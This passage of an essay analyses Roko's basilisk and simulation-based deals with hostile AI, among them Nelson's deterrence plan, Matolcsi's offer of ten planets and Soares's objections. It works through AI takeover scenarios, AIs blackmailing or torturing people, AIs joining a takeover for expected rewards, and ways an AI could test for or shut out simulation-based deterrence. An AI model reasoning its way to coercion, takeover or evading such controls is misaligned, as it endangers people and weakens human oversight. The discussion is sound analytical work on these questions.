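| She guesses, and her guess doesn't depend on what he is like | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Her guess depends on it very slightly | 0.101 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| She is less willing to fund an AI that punishes | 0.05 | 0.1 | −51 |

If Alice can't distinguish a real punisher from a bluffer, she gives the same to both, and Bob loses by punishing even if he follows UDT. This makes Yudkowsky's point about knowledge much stronger than his point about timing. Even if Alice gives everything she owns out of fear, Bob's willingness to punish gains him nothing when she would have given a bluffer just as much.

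A defender of the argument could reply that Alice doesn't need detailed knowledge. She can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat her without predicting any of his moves. In the third row, her chance of giving rises by only one in a thousand if Bob is a punisher, which is just enough to make punishment worthwhile.

But people predict that grandmasters will win because they have seen grandmasters play. No one has observed how an AI like Bob treats the people who came before it, so Alice would probably make the same guess whatever he was really like. The third row also assumes that Bob loses little by torturing someone. If he serves human values, he should count his victim's suffering as a loss. With K at 100, the same policy loses him about 89 units.

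The last row represents the commenter's mob with pitchforks. If people oppose an AI because it would torture them, a policy of punishment makes the AI less likely to exist. Roko himself reacted this way, so by his own account the threat might do the opposite of what Bob wanted.

In another comment, Yudkowsky put the probability that a Friendly AI (his term for one that preserves human values) would torture people for not helping to create it at roughly zero. He wrote that if he expected a design to do this, he would build a different AI. He and Roko therefore agreed that nobody should build an AI that tortures donors, but disagreed about whether an AI that followed CEV would do so. Yudkowsky thought that torture and blackmail were contrary to the values it would serve, whereas Roko thought that the number of lives at stake might outweigh this.

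RationalWiki also cites an objection by the novelist Charles Stross. An AI may develop through repeated improvements to a much simpler program, so people alive today would have only a very indirect part in creating it. Stross compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children. This is a good objection if the punishment is supposed to be deserved. But Bob wants to influence people, and he can do that without blaming them. Their indirect role matters to him only because it reduces G.

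### Attempts to revive the argument

One defense of the argument is that the stakes are so large that even a tiny probability is enough. RationalWiki reports that someone in the original discussion thought even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI, and Roko answered that 10^50 lives were at stake. The product of these figures is 10^41 lives.

Yudkowsky had replied in the same discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite aims. If Alice helps one AI, its rival may punish her. His reply resembles the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. The wager holds that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and the objection is that a different god might punish them for that belief. In 2020, Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and accepted that it had the same flaw.

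The objection doesn't require the opposing threats to be equally likely. An AI that rewards its helpers might well be more likely than one that punishes them, but Alice needs some evidence for the difference, and multiplying by 10^50 turns even a tiny error in her estimate into an enormous one. Roko's donors were afraid of punishment for doing too little to save the world, whereas Ziz LaSota, in a blog post that *The New York Times* quoted in 2025, described coming to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save it.

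Roko has since changed his mind about the risks. In *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*, Shapira introduces him as someone who thinks it is easy to make an AI share human goals. Shapira says Roko still sees a high risk of catastrophe from fighting that might break out as people build superintelligent AI, but thinks humanity faces an even higher risk without the AI. If Roko is right, an AI that cares about people has more reason to want to be built early, so G is larger. But G is multiplied by g − h, which is still zero if Alice can't tell a punisher from a bluffer.

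A LessWrong commenter asked why the argument has to be acausal. People could design an AI to reward those who helped build it, and could likewise design one to punish those who refused. This version avoids Yudkowsky's objection about motive, because the AI would punish people as its designers intended, just as Victor's program would publish his secrets without any further decision from him. Alice could also hear about the threat directly from the designers. But the designers would have to want an AI that tortures people, and everyone they threatened would have a reason to stop them before they finished it.

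## Simulated rewards and punishments aimed at an AI

In 2007, three years before Roko's post, Rolf Nelson proposed the reverse of the basilisk on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. In his proposal, people would use a future AI to deter a hostile one.

Nelson imagined that in 2040 people either build a friendly AI or accidentally build a hostile one whose only goal is to work out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. The hostile AI is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware for the job, which would kill everyone. Nelson suggested promising publicly that if the friendly AI arrives, he will ask it to simulate the hostile AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations. The simulation runs until the hostile AI believes it is about to destroy humanity. Nelson switches it off before it finishes C if it goes ahead, but lets it finish if it changes its mind. A real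 hostile AI will have read the promise on the internet, and can't tell whether it is in 2040 or in the simulation.

In his 2007 blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson noted the similarity to Dr. Evil's case and guessed that Elga himself wouldn't surrender. An earlier post gives the example of an AI that wants only a reward signal. Taking over the world is worth 1 to this AI if it disregards people, and 0.999 if it leaves them reasonably free. If it is in the simulation and disregards people, it gets 0. Let p be its credence that it is in the simulation.

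```
Expected reward from disregarding people:   (1 − p) × 1
Expected reward from leaving them free:     0.999
```

It should leave people free if p is above 0.001. Nelson thought his plan would probably fail but might be worth trying because so much was at stake.

### What the AI stands to lose

An AI that wants reward for itself is in the same position as a selfish Dave, who feared he was one of the copies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed such AIs in a February 2026 post on "reward-seekers". People or other AIs might commit to simulating a reward-seeker to influence it, which Redwood calls "anthropic capture".

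The AI that wants to finish calculation C needn't care about itself. Even if it is in a simulation, the computer running the simulation is real, and so is any calculation the AI completes there. The AI minds being switched off only because C would remain unfinished.

Suppose that the AI wants as many paperclips as possible in the real world and is indifferent to its own pain and survival. Paperclips in a simulation don't count. If the simulators torture it or switch it off, the number of real paperclips stays the same. It should therefore act as if it were real, because if it is simulated, nothing it does affects the number of real paperclips. The simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem reasoned the same way when she didn't care about the real chooser's money.

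To influence this AI, the simulators have to make the number of paperclips in their own world depend on what it does. Even punishment of its actual self would matter to the AI only if it reduced the number of paperclips, so the AI doesn't need to know whether the simulation is really itself or can suffer.

### Ten planets for one

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes rewarding an unaligned AI for sparing humanity. If people build a friendly AI and settle much of the universe, they would simulate many civilisations that are about to build AI, and watch what a hostile AI does when it takes over in one of these simulations. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and alter its own code so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do both before it becomes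 clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators would then give it ten real planets to use as it likes, within some moral limits, whereas an AI that refuses would get at best a computer to run on.

Suppose the AI values each planet equally, as raw material for paperclips, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is in one of these simulations. If it is, it gains ten planets by sparing humanity and loses nothing, because the Earth it gives up is simulated. If it is in the real world, it loses one planet by sparing humanity.

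```
Expected gain from sparing humanity:   0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 planets
```

Sparing humanity is worthwhile for the AI if 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 1 in 11, or about 9.1 per cent. For a loss of c and a reward of b, the threshold is c/(b + c).

An AI that leaves the Earth habitable may give up far more than one planet. It may take longer to build its first factories, and distant galaxies move permanently out of reach in the meantime. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay loses at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within reach. A reward of ten planets wouldn't make up for that, but a ten-millionth of the simulators' resources would, and the threshold would again be 1 in 11.

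Matolcsi accepts that this is acausal trade. People in worlds where things go well pay for AIs in other worlds to spare people there. Let q be the probability that people succeed in building a friendly AI, and N the number of simulations they then run. An AI that follows UDT compares the two policies before asking which world it is in, and spares humanity if

```
q × N × b  >  (1 − q) × c
```

Only the total reward, N × b, matters here. A million simulations that each offer ten planets should influence the AI as much as one that offers ten million planets. Soares and several other readers raised this objection to Matolcsi's emphasis on the number of simulations. Matolcsi agreed that the number is irrelevant to an ideal reasoner of this kind, but thought the first hostile AI might follow something like CDT and might respond better if it was probably in a simulation.

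Whether the AI would spare humanity depends on its view of self-locating belief. Suppose q is 1 per cent and people would run 1,000 simulations, each with a reward of ten planets. A thirder who follows CDT expects ten simulated AIs for every 0.99 real ones, so its credence in being simulated is about 91 per cent and it spares humanity. A halfer's credence stays at 1 per cent however many simulations there are. It expects to gain 0.1 planets and lose 0.99 by sparing humanity, so it doesn't. It would if people instead ran a single simulation with a reward of all 10,000 planets.

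The trade can't benefit both sides if both care only about how many planets they control. The AI gains on average only if people give away more planets than they save. Matolcsi admits it is a bad deal for someone who thinks value simply increases with resources. The trade appeals to people who would give up several empty planets in one world so that everyone they know can survive in another.

### Detecting the simulation or ignoring it

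Before Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that an AI would know when it had reached the real world, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it. For example, the AI could factor enormous numbers, or make superhumanly clever trades and see whether the stock market responded as a market of real people would.

These tests might expose a simulation built with today's technology, but Matolcsi's simulators would have the resources of many galaxies. If necessary, they could let life evolve on a real planet under a fake sky. Their terms also rule out testing. An AI in a simulation loses the ten planets if it investigates before altering its code, so an AI that can't already tell where it is risks the same loss by testing as by refusing.

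One LessWrong commenter suggested that a hostile AI could protect itself from Nelson's threat by removing its own ability to understand it before looking at the outside world. But Nelson would switch off any simulated AI that went on to destroy humanity, whether or not it understood why. In his example, an AI that removes this ability and disregards people can still expect a payoff of only 1 − p. The defense works only if the simulators would abandon their plan on learning that the AI couldn't respond to it.

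An AI may also ignore the argument for no good reason. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson observed that people never change their behaviour because of arguments that they might be in a simulation, and suggested that the reason may also apply to other intelligent beings. The AI's creators might also have programmed it to assume that its world is real. *Message to Any Future AI* tries to persuade the AI that it is probably in a simulation designed to test its benevolence towards humans, with an unknown number of further simulations outside that one.

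### Whether the simulators can pay this AI

Soares mainly doubts that the surviving humans would have enough resources to offer the AI. He distinguishes a person's uncertainty about whether humanity will succeed from the share of quantum branches in which it does. Someone might put the chance of success at 20 per cent because she doesn't know how hard the problem is, even though the outcome is the same in nearly every branch. If humanity survives only when 75 fifty-fifty quantum events all go the right way, it survives in about one branch in 4 × 10^22. Soares estimated that the survivors could then hardly secure a single star for people in the other branches, even if they offered all their matter in exchange.

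Matolcsi thinks history is too chaotic for success to be so rare. He adds that the people who reward the AI could come from a world that split off from the doomed one 200 years earlier rather than at the last minute, as long as their civilisation was similar enough to make the same kind of promise. Soares replies that people in such distantly related worlds would have a vast number of doomed worlds to rescue. But he agrees that 75 chance events would very probably be enough to save a doomed world if they could start 50 years back.

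Under the formula, the required offer depends heavily on the success rate. If one similar civilisation in 1,000 succeeds, each success has to offer a total of just over 999 planets, which is trivial for a civilisation that controls galaxies. If one in 4 × 10^22 succeeds, the offer has to exceed 4 × 10^22 planets. Nelson's blog avoids the problem with an artificial case in which a coin toss decides which of two volunteers builds an AI. Only one of them can make it friendly, so a good outcome is as likely as a bad one.

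The survivors also don't know which AI destroyed the other worlds. Its goal may have been to make paperclips or giant gold obelisks. If there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of hostile AI, the simulators can run only a thousandth as many simulations of each kind. But each kind is also only a thousandth as likely to have taken over a real world, so both sides of the formula shrink by the same factor and the trade still works.

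Soares replied that the simulators would be bad at guessing which kinds of AI will arise. They might spread their payments over a million kinds when only 1,000 ever arise, and each of those 1,000 would receive a thousandth of what the simulators intended. Matolcsi answered that a young AI wouldn't know whether it was one of the 1,000 either. In his example, a paperclip maximiser and a corkscrew maximiser know that one of them is simulated, but not which one. He argued that both should give up a planet, although neither is a copy of the other.

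I find no settled answer in their exchange.

Matolcsi's answer works if the AI has no better idea than the simulators of which AIs arise. Soares thinks the AI does have a better idea, because "I am in the physical world" is a simpler explanation of what it sees than "I am in one particular simulation that somebody in the physical world chose to run".

The survivors must also want to keep the promise. One of Matolcsi's readers compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune that way. The AI doesn't need to be sure that the survivors will keep their word. If it thinks there is an even chance, they can compensate by offering twice as much.

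### Simulators with other demands

A hostile AI that has taken over could run simulations to reassure its younger self that it can safely disregard people. This resembles the competition in creating brains that worried Elga, but it doesn't work for an AI that wants only real paperclips. Suppose the extra simulations offer no reward and are so numerous that the AI's credence in being in a human simulation falls from 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent, while its credence in being real falls from 80 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Its expected gain from sparing humanity is now 0.012 planets, smaller than before but still positive. If the AI wants to survive, however, its older self could promise long lives to all the simulated copies, and the younger AI would then have less to fear from refusing to spare humanity.

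Simulators who reward the opposite behaviour are a greater problem. Soares asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than skill at making paperclips, or a willingness to make corkscrews. Suppose the AI has a credence of 20 per cent that it is in a simulation run by humans, who give it ten planets for sparing humanity, and a credence of r that it is in one run by rivals, who give it ten planets for disregarding people. If it is in neither, disregarding people gains it one planet. Sparing humanity is then worth 2 planets on average, and disregarding people is worth 10r + (0.8 − r). The AI disregards people if r is above about 13.3 per cent, so the rivals can determine its choice even if it thinks them less likely than the humans.

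Matolcsi expects humanity's descendants to have at least as much reason as anyone else to simulate this moment in history. But hostile AIs might have reasons to simulate it too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises the speculative possibility that some AIs will help with a takeover because they expect the winning AIs to reward them afterwards.

A recent LessWrong post argues that some goals give people a reason to build an AI that has them, and that such goals are likely to be overrepresented among simulators. The most successful such AI might simulate others and reward them for creating more AIs like itself. It wouldn't need to threaten torture, because people work harder for something they think is good and avoid discussing something horrible.

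This gives a reason to expect rewards for creating such an AI rather than for preventing it, which is missing from the "many gods" objection. But the goal spreads only if people already take the simulators seriously enough to act on their wishes. The argument also includes no estimate of how such simulators compare in number with humanity's descendants, which the AI would need to choose between the two groups.

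### Whether a promise avoids the objections to threats

Soares argues that a well-designed agent would ignore simulators who spend resources on giving it low rewards, for the same reason it would refuse to pay Victor. The simulators would have to carry out the punishment even if they knew it would never work, and people who adopt the plan because it might work are unlikely to do that.

Whether Nelson's proposal is a threat depends on what the AI wants. If it wants C finished, an unfinished simulation leaves it no worse off than no simulation would, so the proposal is an offer. If it cares about the average reward of all its copies, adding copies that receive nothing makes it worse off, so the proposal is a threat. Matolcsi tries to avoid making a threat by ensuring that every simulated AI is glad to exist, including those that refuse. For an AI that wants only to survive, he suggests certain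 survival if it hands power to a friendly successor, a 50 per cent chance if it merely spares humanity, and up to 25 per cent if it does neither.

The paperclip maximiser has no reason to refuse ten planets on principle, because accepting encourages simulators to reward it rather than hurt it. Accepting can still encourage harm to others, since rival simulators may be offering it planets for destroying humanity. The human simulators may also cause suffering by creating civilisations for the AI to conquer. Matolcsi would prefer to populate these civilisations with actors or beings without experiences, and otherwise to give the inhabitants a good afterlife.

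Promises are also harder to believe in one respect, because a promise that works must then be kept, while a threat that works never has to be carried out. By the time the simulators give the reward, their own world is safe, and nothing they do can cause an AI in another world to spare anyone. Bob had the same difficulty with punishing Alice. The simulators' rewards can save people only if a hostile AI can distinguish civilisations that keep their promises from those that don't. Matolcsi hopes his post will serve as evidence, because an AI that reads it will learn that some people sincerely intend to keep the promise. The post would be better evidence if civilisations that later broke their word were less likely to produce such posts.
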